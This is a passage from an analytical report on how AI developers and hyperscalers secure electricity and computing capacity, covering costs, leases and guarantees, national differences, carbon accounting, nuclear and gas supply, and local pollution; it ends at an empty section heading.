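AI developers that rent their computers rarely pay for electricity directly, and the price of computing matters far more to them than the price of power. Eliahou Ontiveros told *Catalyst* that about half of the capacity Amazon and Microsoft build goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, which lack the credit ratings to finance it all themselves. He estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion for a company that builds its own and $60 billion to $70 billion for one that pays someone else to provide it. The difference of at least $10 billion would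 cover the site's electricity for more than 20 years at $60 per megawatt-hour.

Relative to what they spend on computing, ordinary businesses are probably more exposed to power prices than AI companies. Their servers usually cost much less per kilowatt than AI servers, so electricity is a larger part of their computing costs. If the price doubled from $60 per megawatt-hour, a business with a steady draw of 800 kilowatts would pay another $420,000 a year, assuming its lease passes the cost on. In 2024, Gartner advised businesses to negotiate long-term contracts for data center services with reasonable power rates, and to allow for significant cost increases when planning new products. This advice is sensible for a tenant that pays for its own electricity, but it matters less to a company that only buys access to an AI model, because electricity is a small part of what the model costs to run.

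### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

An AI developer's profits can suffer when it needs more computing than it has arranged in advance, as Anthropic's latest results show. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

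The short-term agreements totaled $5 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the adjusted margin is a better measure of how the expensive computing affected profit.

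Electricity can have accounted for very little of that $5 billion. At Huang's price of $40 billion per gigawatt a year, $5 billion would rent half a gigawatt for three months. The electricity would cost about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, or 1% of the rent. On the long contracts Cape Fear Advisors describes, the same capacity would have cost between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Anthropic may have paid different prices, but this rough comparison suggests that arranging the capacity earlier would have saved it billions of dollars, compared with tens of millions if the electricity had been free.

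The results don't show why computing was so scarce. A lack of power, the memory shortage and Anthropic's growth may all have contributed. Anthropic's revenue had grown to about 12 times its level a year earlier, and few companies could have arranged enough capacity for that in advance. Neither Nolan nor MarketWatch reports that Anthropic blamed electricity.

The quarter also suggests that AI developers can't always pass higher costs on to customers. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, Nolan reports, possibly because competitors were cutting prices too. That is more than a gigawatt of electricity would cost for a year at $60 per megawatt-hour.

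Anthropic plans to replace the short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in data centers dedicated to its own use. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to MarketWatch. The switch should lower what Anthropic pays per unit of computing, but it also makes the company more like the owner of the half-empty site, because it will owe much of the money even if its customers need less computing than it expects. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue doesn't keep up.

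## Whether secured power gives a lasting lead over rivals

A company that opens a gigawatt of computing a year before its competitors can earn billions of dollars that they can't. Wang's term "battle ground" also implies that one company's gain is another's loss. This is true of a particular site or turbine, since only one buyer gets it. But manufacturers can build more turbines and utilities can build more lines, so a company that loses one site can usually get another later. The size of its rival's lead depends on how long that takes.

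Rivals go after the same capacity. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*, Google and Microsoft were reportedly in talks with the data center developer Nscale before Anthropic took the capacity. Microsoft left after reviewing its data centers and power needs, and Google's talks ended after a review of its computing requirements and spending. If this secondhand account is right, Anthropic got the capacity because two richer companies chose not to take it.

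### Five stages of secured power

Companies and reporters use "secured" for commitments of very different strength. It helps to separate five stages:

- **Announced:** the company has named a size and usually a place, but can still walk away cheaply.
- **Contracted:** it has signed a lease or supply agreement that commits it to pay.
- **Permitted:** regulators have approved the building or its power plant.
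- **Under construction:** crews are working on the site.
- **Delivering:** the site is drawing power and running chips.

A company can start generating power before it has a permit for its permanent plant, as xAI did in Southaven with temporary turbines. A contract can also be signed long before delivery. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that come with termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that, or 2%, falls before October 2027.

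The best evidence is for sites that are already running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to the computers at each site. In November 2026, the three largest sites served three different AI developers, and the largest had only 26% more power than the third largest, so no developer had a large lead at a single site.

Evidence for the other stages is patchier. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five sites that the AI computing company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, and S&P Global (2026) gives the status of one of them. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the share-trading platform Augment, describes Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon. Quartz (2026) gives the planned size of Stargate, OpenAI's venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft's total, the weakest figure in the table, comes from an unsigned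 compilation, Galileo Research (2026).

Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, named a site under construction in Haskell County, Texas, but did not give its size. It also mentioned "multiple gigawatts" of projects "in development, or under construction". The table omits these projects because the phrase combines two stages.

| Company | Site or deal | Stage | Capacity | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
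| Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | Delivering | 1,037 MW | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | All data centers | Delivering | about 6,000 MW | Early 2026 | Galileo Research |
| Google | Haskell County, Texas | Under construction | No figure | December 2025 | Alphabet |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | Announced | 2,000 MW | 2025 | CSIS |
| Meta | Two gas plants, Ohio | Under construction | 400 MW | November 2025 | Pandey and colleagues |
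| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | Delivering | 824 MW | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Stargate, all sites | Announced | about 7,000 MW | May 2026 | Quartz |
| Anthropic | Amazon agreement | Contracted | up to 5,000 MW | April 2026 | Augment |
| Anthropic | Five Fluidstack sites | Contracted | 1,428 MW | August 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | River Bend, one of the five | Under construction | 245 MW | September 2026 | S&P Global |
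| xAI | Colossus 2, Memphis | Delivering | 946 MW | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| xAI | Permanent gas plant, Southaven | Permitted | 1,200 MW | March 2026 | Mississippi regulators |

These rows can't be added up to get company totals. Amazon owns New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses its chips. Stargate's planned total includes Abilene, and Microsoft's figure includes ordinary cloud computing. The two gas plant rows give generator capacity, while most of the others give power for computers.

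Large sites also open in parts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that the Indiana site will reach 1,925 MW in early 2028. Microsoft started up its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in June 2026, according to Xpert.Digital, but Epoch AI had forecast that it would not be fully running until September 2027. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in January 2028.

### What hyperscalers and AI developers can do

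Hyperscalers have cash, strong credit and long experience buying electricity, and they sign long-term contracts with power plants, including nuclear ones. On Latitude Media's *Catalyst*, Eliahou Ontiveros called Google the most sophisticated of them and said that Google and Amazon were the most aggressive in placing deposits with utilities. Meta, which doesn't run a cloud business for outside customers, was the first of the four hyperscalers to adopt on-site power on a large scale.

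In December 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on debt to buy Intersect, which develops solar, battery and gas projects alongside data centers. The sale closed on 10 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). Google got Intersect's staff and the projects the two companies were already developing together, but not Intersect's operating plants in Texas or any of its California business. Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition* reports that the owners moved Intersect's grid-tied power business into a new company, IPX Power.

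So Google bought mainly the ability to build and, to a lesser extent, electricity. Analysts told S&P Global that the deal marked a shift in how data center companies obtain power and the skills to produce it. The deal is also one of the clearer cases of a gain at rivals' expense, since a developer that works for Google is no longer free to build for Microsoft. But skilled people can leave, and Shayle Kann, the host of *Catalyst*, said energy specialists were changing employers much as AI researchers do, and that Microsoft had lost several.

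AI developers mostly rent their computing capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It must also pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity whether or not it uses it, but only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

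All three of those suppliers compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* reports that the company warned investors these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini (2026)). To depend on them less, Anthropic has started leasing data centers dedicated to its own work, for which partners find the land and power. In August 2026 it announced one such partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, two investors that will own the sites and provide most of the equity (Macquarie (2026)). Anthropic still relies on the credit of others, but it has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's power purchase contract.

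### Google's guarantee at River Bend

Hut 8, a company with roots in bitcoin mining, obtained 330 MW of power from the utility Entergy Louisiana for its River Bend campus north of Baton Rouge, and may get up to 1,000 MW more. In December 2025 it leased the first part of the campus, with 245 MW for computers, to a subsidiary of Fluidstack for 15 years (Hut 8, 2025). Anthropic will train and run its models there.

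The lease is worth $7.0 billion, and the rent rises by 3% a year. Fluidstack can renew three times for five years each, which would bring the total to about $17.7 billion. Fluidstack pays the site's running costs on top of the rent, and it has the right to make the first offer for up to 1,000 MW if Hut 8 expands the campus.

Anthropic will pay Fluidstack, Fluidstack will pay Hut 8, and Hut 8 will repay the lenders who financed the building. Few lenders would risk billions of dollars on a promise by Fluidstack, a startup, to pay rent until 2042. Google therefore agreed to cover "all rent and certain other financial obligations" if Fluidstack doesn't pay, according to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). The rating agency S&P rates Google's parent AA+. With Google backing the lease, Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of investment-grade notes, the law firm King & Spalding reports.

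The terms imply a first-year rent of about $376 million, or $128 per kilowatt a month. That is within the usual range for large tenants, so Fluidstack doesn't seem to be paying a large premium for a site with power.

A separate loan gives a rough idea of what such a guarantee is worth. According to Epoch AI, investors who financed Google-designed AI chips for Anthropic charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt, which the chip company Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on a part without backing. The gap is partly due to the backed lenders also being repaid first. If Google's promise cut Hut 8's interest rate by the full 2.75 points, Hut 8 would save about $89 million a year.

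Google gains in other ways. It received a 5.4% stake in the bitcoin miner Cipher for guaranteeing $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's lease at a Cipher site in Texas (Fortune (2025)). Hut 8 announced no such stake for Google at River Bend. But the Fluidstack sites will house Google's chips, which Eliahou Ontiveros values at about $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the chips for River Bend would cost about $4.9 billion. He estimates that Google has taken on $50 billion of obligations across all its guarantees for Anthropic, to support 4 to 5 GW.

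Google's promise protects lenders if the tenant stops paying, but it doesn't protect Anthropic if the building or the electricity is late. River Bend was still under construction in September 2026, with the first computer hall due in the second quarter of 2027 and the others later that year.

Google competes with Anthropic in AI models, but it also owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips and cloud services. In July 2026 the bitcoin miner TeraWulf leased Anthropic a Kentucky site for 20 years in a $19 billion deal, despite local opposition, according to Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*. By November Google had agreed to act as guarantor for this site too, reports ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). One competitor guaranteeing another's rent fits poorly with Gartner's description of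 power as a battleground.

### How early buyers hold scarce capacity

Once a utility has promised one site a 500 MW grid connection, its engineers must include that load when they study the next applicant. The second applicant may then need a new line or transformer that the first did not, even if the first never uses all 500 MW.

Eliahou Ontiveros recalled that American utilities had about 150 GW of contracted load at the end of 2025, and attributed much of it to Google and Amazon. BloombergNEF expects all American data centers to have 118 GW in 2030, so customers have probably reserved far more than they will use by then. A company that expects utilities to miss their dates has good reason to reserve power in several places, so the excess doesn't prove that anyone is trying to shut out rivals. But the reservations are an obstacle to the next applicant whatever the motive.

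Turbine orders work similarly, since a buyer's deposit holds a delivery slot. But buyers resell slots, so a latecomer with enough money can still get one at a premium.

New users can also get a power connection by leasing a site that has one. Hut 8, Cipher and TeraWulf all had experience finding large amounts of power for bitcoin mining. They had little reason to keep AI developers out, and now use their head start to earn rent by leasing sites to them.

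Smaller AI companies have a harder time securing power. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, expanded its contracted power from about 1.3 GW at the end of 2024 to 3.5 GW. According to Eliahou Ontiveros, it has added hardly any since the third quarter of 2025, when investors became less willing to buy the bonds of riskier companies. A smaller company has to provide the guarantees that utilities demand and also satisfy construction lenders, who usually want a tenant or guarantor with investment-grade credit.

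Minimum payments, also called take-or-pay terms, add to the risk. If a small company reserves 100 MW with an 85% minimum payment and its main customer leaves, it still owes the utility for 85 MW. Amazon could move other work to the site, but the small company may have none to move. These terms also make hoarding power more expensive, though the added expense will affect the richest companies least.

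Some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data center agreements last 20 years and make it pay for fuel with no cap on the price, Global Data Center Hub reports. Its Broadcom chip leases last five years, so the chips could be replaced three times during one power contract.

Epoch AI is more hopeful, concluding from Anthropic's deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading AI developers. Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a program it announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, and investors lent $4.5 billion of that with no guarantee from Broadcom. This is compatible with CoreWeave's trouble, because lenders' willingness to back a fast-growing developer with supplier support does little to help a company without it. Eliahou Ontiveros expected Nvidia to start supporting its own customers more in the second half of 2026, since it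 could otherwise lose chip sales to Google and Amazon.

### Why a lead may fade

AI capacity is growing so fast that a fixed lead in gigawatts soon becomes a small share of the total. On EPRI's trend, an extra gigawatt equaled 10% of the world's AI capacity in 2025 but will equal less than 1% in 2030. To stay ahead, a company has to keep winning new sites.

xAI's history is the best evidence that a lead in power doesn't guarantee a lead in AI. It built Colossus 1 in four months, but now rents the site's computers to Anthropic, a direct competitor. PitchBook (2026) puts the deal at $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 MW and 220,000 GPUs, until May 2029. That is up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, more than even the $40 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang assumes. xAI's speed earned its owner a great deal of money, but Anthropic gets the computing.

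Resale helps a company without secured power catch up, but the owner can take the capacity back. Either side can end the Colossus deal with 90 days' notice, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors count two such agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and take back the capacity by early April, before River Bend is due to open fully.

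Buyers who missed out on turbines can turn to piston engines, which also weakens an early lead. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a leading model, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests, a company with less power could still match a rival's model. But it would find it harder to match the rival's sales, because serving customers takes electricity however little computing the training needed. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute".

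Securing power early has some lasting advantages. A grid connection is useful for decades, while the chips it powers need replacing after about five years. At EPRI's rate of improvement, chips bought five years later would do about five times as much computing on the same connection, and the owner could install them without joining the queue again. Early revenue can also pay for the next site. The lead is likely to be a year or two, and a company can renew it if it has the money. This favors Google and Amazon over CoreWeave but gives Google and Amazon much less of an advantage over each other.

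### The United States, China and Europe

Countries can't use each other's grids, so a national advantage in electricity supply could last longer than a company's. One unofficial comparison puts new generating capacity in 2025 at 543 GW in China and 55 GW in the United States.

Those are presumably nameplate figures, which overstate how much new demand either country can serve. If all of China's 543 GW were solar and PJM's 13% factor applied there, China would add about 71 GW of accredited capacity. Even on this pessimistic assumption, that is nearly five times the 15 GW a year that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add.

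China's own demand takes up much of the new supply. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), the energy analyst David Fishman said that the country adds more electricity demand each year than Germany uses in total. He also said that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80% to 100%, against about 15% on typical American grids. If his figure counts wind and solar at full output, the usable margin is smaller. But China has idle coal plants that it could use if AI demand exceeded new supply. Fishman said that planners there treat data centers as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply".

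Chips limit China more than power does. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site under the heading "China's compute gap". EPRI assumes that the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, despite its crowded grids.

Plentiful electricity can make up for part of this. Chips' computing per watt improves by about 40% a year, so a data center whose chips are two years behind needs about twice the electricity for the same work. China can afford that because electricity is a small part of the total cost, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. China's spare power would matter far more if its manufacturers learned to mass-produce competitive chips, or if Washington relaxed its controls.

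Europe lacks China's spare power and America's chip companies, and it pays much more for gas than the United States does. The European Union's main answer is a plan for AI "gigafactories", large computing centers funded with both public and private money. In 2025, the European Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each. At the ratio of power to chips in the Colossus 1 deal, each gigafactory would need about 140 MW, about a seventh of what New Carlisle already has, though newer chips would need more.

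A 140 MW site is much easier to connect to the grid than a gigawatt site, and governments can put each smaller site where the grid has room. A few such centers would not let Europe catch up with the American hyperscalers, but they could give European researchers and companies computing power that doesn't depend on American data center owners. For now, American companies would still design most of the chips.

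## Whether secure supply can also be low-carbon

The American hyperscalers have all promised to cut their emissions to net zero or below, but the power they can get soonest often comes from gas. In 2024 Gartner predicted that data centers would increase carbon dioxide emissions in the short term and advised companies to re-evaluate their climate goals. In 2025 it expected gas to be data centers' main power source in the near term, but called the dominance of fossil fuels in on-site generation "not sustainable" and expected clean alternatives to be viable by the end of the decade. In June 2026 Gartner called only for "sustainable, scalable growth" and didn't recommend any source of electricity.

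### The carbon from a gigawatt of gas

Suppose a 1 GW data center uses 7.0 TWh a year, as in the earlier cost example, and gets all of it from gas. A megawatt-hour is 3.41 million Btu, so a plant that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 5.7 million Btu to produce one. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide, by the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard factor. The plant therefore emits about 300 kg per megawatt-hour, or 2.1 million metric tons a year for the site. The other gas rows use the efficiencies given earlier for each type of equipment.

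| Power source for a 1 GW site | CO₂ per MWh | CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | 300 kg | 2.1 million tons |
| Fuel cells running on gas | 320–370 kg | 2.2–2.6 million tons |
| Piston engines | 450 kg | 3.2 million tons |
| Small turbines | 450–550 kg | 3.2–3.8 million tons |
| Average grid power, Microsoft's sites | 325 kg | 2.3 million tons |

Manufacturers usually quote efficiencies that leave out some of the fuel's heat, so real emissions from the gas plants are probably about a tenth higher than the table shows. The last row is the grid emissions in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) divided by the electricity the company used. An efficient gas plant emits about as much as the average grid that serves Microsoft, while small turbines emit 40% to 70% more. The companies in the greatest hurry mostly buy small turbines and engines.

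These are large amounts even for a hyperscaler. Google's parent, Alphabet, had operational emissions of 2.9 million tons in 2025 after counting its clean energy purchases, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. One gigawatt of small turbines would more than double that figure if Google ran them itself, because a company can't cancel emissions from its own plants by buying clean electricity elsewhere.

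Leaks make natural gas worse for the climate because its main component, methane, is a powerful greenhouse gas. In a letter to Meta, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee warned that without adequate controls on methane, gas power can be as carbon-intensive as coal. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Meta is trying to offset some of these emissions by paying for cleaner gas production elsewhere.

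Meta's reported emissions don't yet fully include its largest gas projects. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing more than 5,200 MW of new gas plants in Louisiana to serve Meta's data centers. If the plants are efficient and run at 80% of capacity, they will emit about 11 million tons a year, nearly as much as Meta reported for its entire business in 2025.

### What the four hyperscalers reported

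Emissions rose by 16% at Amazon, 18% at Google, 25% at Microsoft and 45% at Meta in their latest reports. The table gives each company's total based on the average emissions of the grids where it operates, and its total after subtracting the effect of its clean power contracts and certificates.

| Company and period | Total using grid averages (million tons) | Total after clean power contracts (million tons) | Clean capacity contracted |
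|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 31.2 | 18.8 | about 35 GW |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 40 GW, of which 19 GW is running |
| Meta, 2025 | 21.7 | 11.9 | over 30 GW, less than half running |
| Amazon, 2025 | no comparable figure | 80.9 | 42 GW |

The capacity figures come from S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*, Harder and Amazon. Meta's emissions data come from Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026). Amazon's emissions total is high partly because it includes deliveries and the goods Amazon makes. Purchased electricity accounts for only 5% of the total, or about 4 million tons, but those emissions grew 34% in a year.

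Clean electricity alone wouldn't bring these companies' emissions to zero. About 85% of Google's total emissions after contracts come from suppliers and other indirect sources, including server manufacturing and data center construction. Meta's emissions from capital goods, which include new buildings and servers, rose 58%.

Google aims for net zero by 2030, but its emissions are 81% above their 2019 level, according to the news site ESG Dive. Google acknowledges in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its climate goals are "getting harder" to reach. Microsoft still plans to be carbon negative by 2030, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. Amazon's target date is 2040, and its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects data centers to keep raising its emissions for years, according to *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint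 ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026). Meta is the only one of the four to say publicly that it may change its date. In November, its executives said they were re-evaluating the 2030 goal, but they did not say when they would decide.

### How a data center can use gas at night and report none

Most companies match their electricity use with clean energy over a whole year. For example, the owner of a data center that uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, could match that use by contracting with a solar farm that produces 300 MWh an hour for eight hours a day. During those eight hours, the data center uses 800 MWh and other customers use the remaining 1,600 MWh. For the other 16 hours, the data center draws 1,600 MWh from whatever plants are running, often gas or coal.

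The data center is rated 100% clean under annual matching, with zero electricity emissions. Its score would be 33% under hourly matching, which counts only the 800 MWh that the farm produced while the data center was using it.

Reported emissions from purchased electricity can differ greatly depending on the accounting method. By grid averages, the electricity Microsoft bought in North America caused 6.3 million tons of emissions in the year to June 2025. After counting contracts and certificates, Microsoft reported 1,232 tons. Meta (2025) similarly reported 1,358 tons for its electricity worldwide in 2024, compared with 6.0 million by grid averages.

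A company's reported emissions can also jump mainly because of accounting. Microsoft's worldwide electricity emissions, after accounting for its energy contracts, rose about tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tons. Calculated from grid averages, they rose only 21%. In February 2025 Microsoft had stopped buying short-term certificates from existing renewable plants, most of which would have run anyway. It says it wants to spend the money on projects that add new power. The higher figure is more accurate, but anyone who saw only the tenfold rise would think Microsoft had started burning far more coal and gas.

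In 2025 Google bought or used enough renewable electricity to match its consumption over the year, but on an hourly basis its data centers averaged 65% carbon-free power, down from 66% in 2024. The hourly share was 13% in Asia-Pacific, where S&P Global notes that land for wind and solar is scarce. It was 86% at Google's data center in Mesa, Arizona, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

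If 35% of Google's electricity were not matched with clean power, its emissions, calculated from grid averages, would be about 5.3 million tons, nearly twice the 2.8 million it reports after counting its clean power contracts. The true figure would probably be higher, because the unmatched power comes from fossil plants and the grid average includes clean ones.

Annual matching can still reduce emissions. In the solar example, the 1,600 MWh that went to other customers may have let a coal plant run less. The benefit depends on where the farm is, since another solar farm avoids few emissions on a grid that already has too much power at noon. Amazon defends its own approach on this basis, saying it prioritizes projects in regions where they avoid the most emissions. A data center in Virginia can therefore reduce emissions by paying for a wind farm in a coal-heavy state, but that wind farm won't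 help supply Virginia on a winter night.

### The fight over the accounting rules

Most corporate carbon reports follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which is revising its Scope 2 rules for purchased electricity. It proposed that companies match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour and buy that power from places that could deliver it to them. It also proposed exemptions for smaller organizations, protection for existing contracts and a start phased over several years.

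GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), published on 29 July, draws on more than 1,100 comments, and Trellis reports very low support for making hourly matching compulsory. GeekWire reports that an Amazon employee group accused the company of pressing standard-setters for weaker rules. Google, by contrast, is buying certificates that record the hour in which a plant produced its power, and promotes this approach in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

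A final rule is at least months away. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) expected a second consultation in late 2026 and publication in 2027. STX Group, a trading firm, doesn't expect the final text before 2028, because the GHG Protocol is merging its rules with an international standard. The Science Based Targets initiative, which vets corporate climate goals, may move sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that its new requirements will make large electricity users disclose how well their clean power matches their consumption hour by hour. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a company from claiming 100%, but it would let customers and investors see how far its hourly matching falls short.

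### Clean power by delivery date

A clean source helps with power security only if it can be built in time and supplies power when the data center needs it. Solar farms with batteries are the quickest new plants to build, at around two years for a large off-grid site, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, but they need large batteries to keep a data center running overnight. Google has agreed to buy all the power from the first two phases of Steel River, an Arkansas project that will eventually have about 2.5 GW of solar panels and 2.9 GWh of batteries. Those batteries could run a 1 GW data center for less than three hours. Running it for 16 hours without sun would take more than five times as much storage, and running it through several cloudy days would take far more.

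Google is also backing Energy Dome, an Italian company whose storage system is meant to deliver power for 8 to 24 hours, long enough to cover a night but not a week of bad weather.

Existing dams are available now, and their output is much steadier. Google's 20-year, $3 billion contract for two hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania covers 670 MW. But those plants already supply the PJM grid, so the contract secures clean power for Google without adding any to the grid.

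Geothermal plants, which use heat from underground, can run day and night. Ormat plans to supply 150 MW in Nevada between 2028 and 2030 under an arrangement with Google and the local utility. Google also has a 115 MW project with Fervo there, and Meta has an agreement with XGS Energy for up to 150 MW in New Mexico. Together these projects would supply up to 415 MW, less than half of what one large AI campus needs. Gartner expects high initial costs and permitting to keep geothermal a niche option for now.

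Nuclear contracts are much larger. S&P Global gives the details of Google's, and the other companies announced theirs between 2024 and January 2026.

| Buyer | Plant | Capacity | Planned start | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Already running | Existing reactors |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | Contract begins in 2027 | Existing reactor |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2027 | Restart |
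| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2029 | Restart |
| Google | Kairos Power, Tennessee | 500 MW | 2030–2035 | New small reactors |
| Meta | Oklo, Ohio | up to 1,200 MW | from 2030 | New small reactors |
| Amazon | X-energy, Washington state | 320 MW at first | Early 2030s | New small reactors |
| Meta | TerraPower, first two units | 690 MW | 2032 | New reactors |
| Google | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Virginia | 200 MW | Early 2030s | Fusion |

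Only the two restarts would bring new nuclear power to the grid before 2030, and they total 1,450 MW. Amazon says it added more than 1,200 MW of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Contracts with running reactors are firm and immediate, but they have the same limitation as the Pennsylvania dams. They can keep an old plant from closing, which matters for emissions, but otherwise they buy electricity that would have gone to someone else.

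The new reactors face more risk. Gartner's *Solving AI’s Power Problem with Nuclear Energy* (2025) predicted that small reactors would power their first data centers by 2030, but warned that the reactors might not be generally available for another eight to ten years (2033 to 2035). It also called the concept unproven and expected early models to cost much more than other plants. Fusion is even less certain, since nobody has built a fusion plant that supplies a grid.

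Companies also sign contracts for carbon-free power long before they receive it. S&P Global (2026) finds that about half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity is still in planning, which prolongs the company's reliance on fossil plants.

### Air pollution in Memphis

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, but nitrogen oxides affect the people nearby, irritating their lungs and helping form ozone and fine particles. In the best-known case, xAI ran gas turbines beside Colossus 1 in Memphis for about a year before it had an air permit. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution.

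The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need a permit in their first year. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center had counted as many as 35 turbines on the site from aerial photographs that spring, and estimated that in heavy use they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Few measurements are available, and they suggest different conclusions. A contractor for the city sampled the air in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The law center objected that the contractor hadn't measured ozone. University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data center had risen 79% since it opened. A peak can reflect a few days of still air, so it is weaker evidence than a rise in the average,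 but a few days of sampling can easily miss a problem. Neither study can establish how much the turbines have affected residents' health. That would take a year or more of monitoring beside the neighborhood and records of when the turbines ran.

xAI maintained that it was complying with the law and promised modern pollution controls on its permanent turbines. The NAACP threatened to sue over the Memphis turbines in 2025, the year before its lawsuit over the Southaven plant.

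Cleaner generating technology can cut much of the local air pollution without solving the climate problem. The fuel cells that replaced turbines in the plans for Project Jupiter would emit far less nitrogen oxide than the turbines, but still more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant.

### Coal plants that stayed open

Coal plants emit about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly two to three times as much as gas plants. Keeping a few of them open can therefore cancel the benefit of many clean power contracts. Gartner warned of this in 2024 without naming a plant. A shareholder resolution at Meta asserts that American utilities are delaying coal closures to supply data centers (PRI, *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*).

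The link between data centers and delayed coal closures is strongest in Georgia. In July 2025 the state's regulators let Georgia Power run coal units at its Bowen and Scherer plants past their planned closing dates, and data centers make up most of the growth in the utility's demand forecast. In Nebraska, Omaha's public utility postponed ending coal use at its North Omaha plant from 2023 to 2026. Google and Meta have large data centers in the area, but the utility also had trouble connecting the gas plants that were meant to replace the coal.

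Other delayed coal closures have less to do with AI. The Brandon Shores plant in Maryland is due to stay open until 2029 because PJM needs it until new transmission lines are ready. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep burning coal, citing a risk of shortages in the Midwest. The owner had already bought a gas plant to replace it. Growing demand from data centers makes such orders easier to justify, but the Campbell order was mainly a political decision.

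### Whether renewables or gas can arrive first

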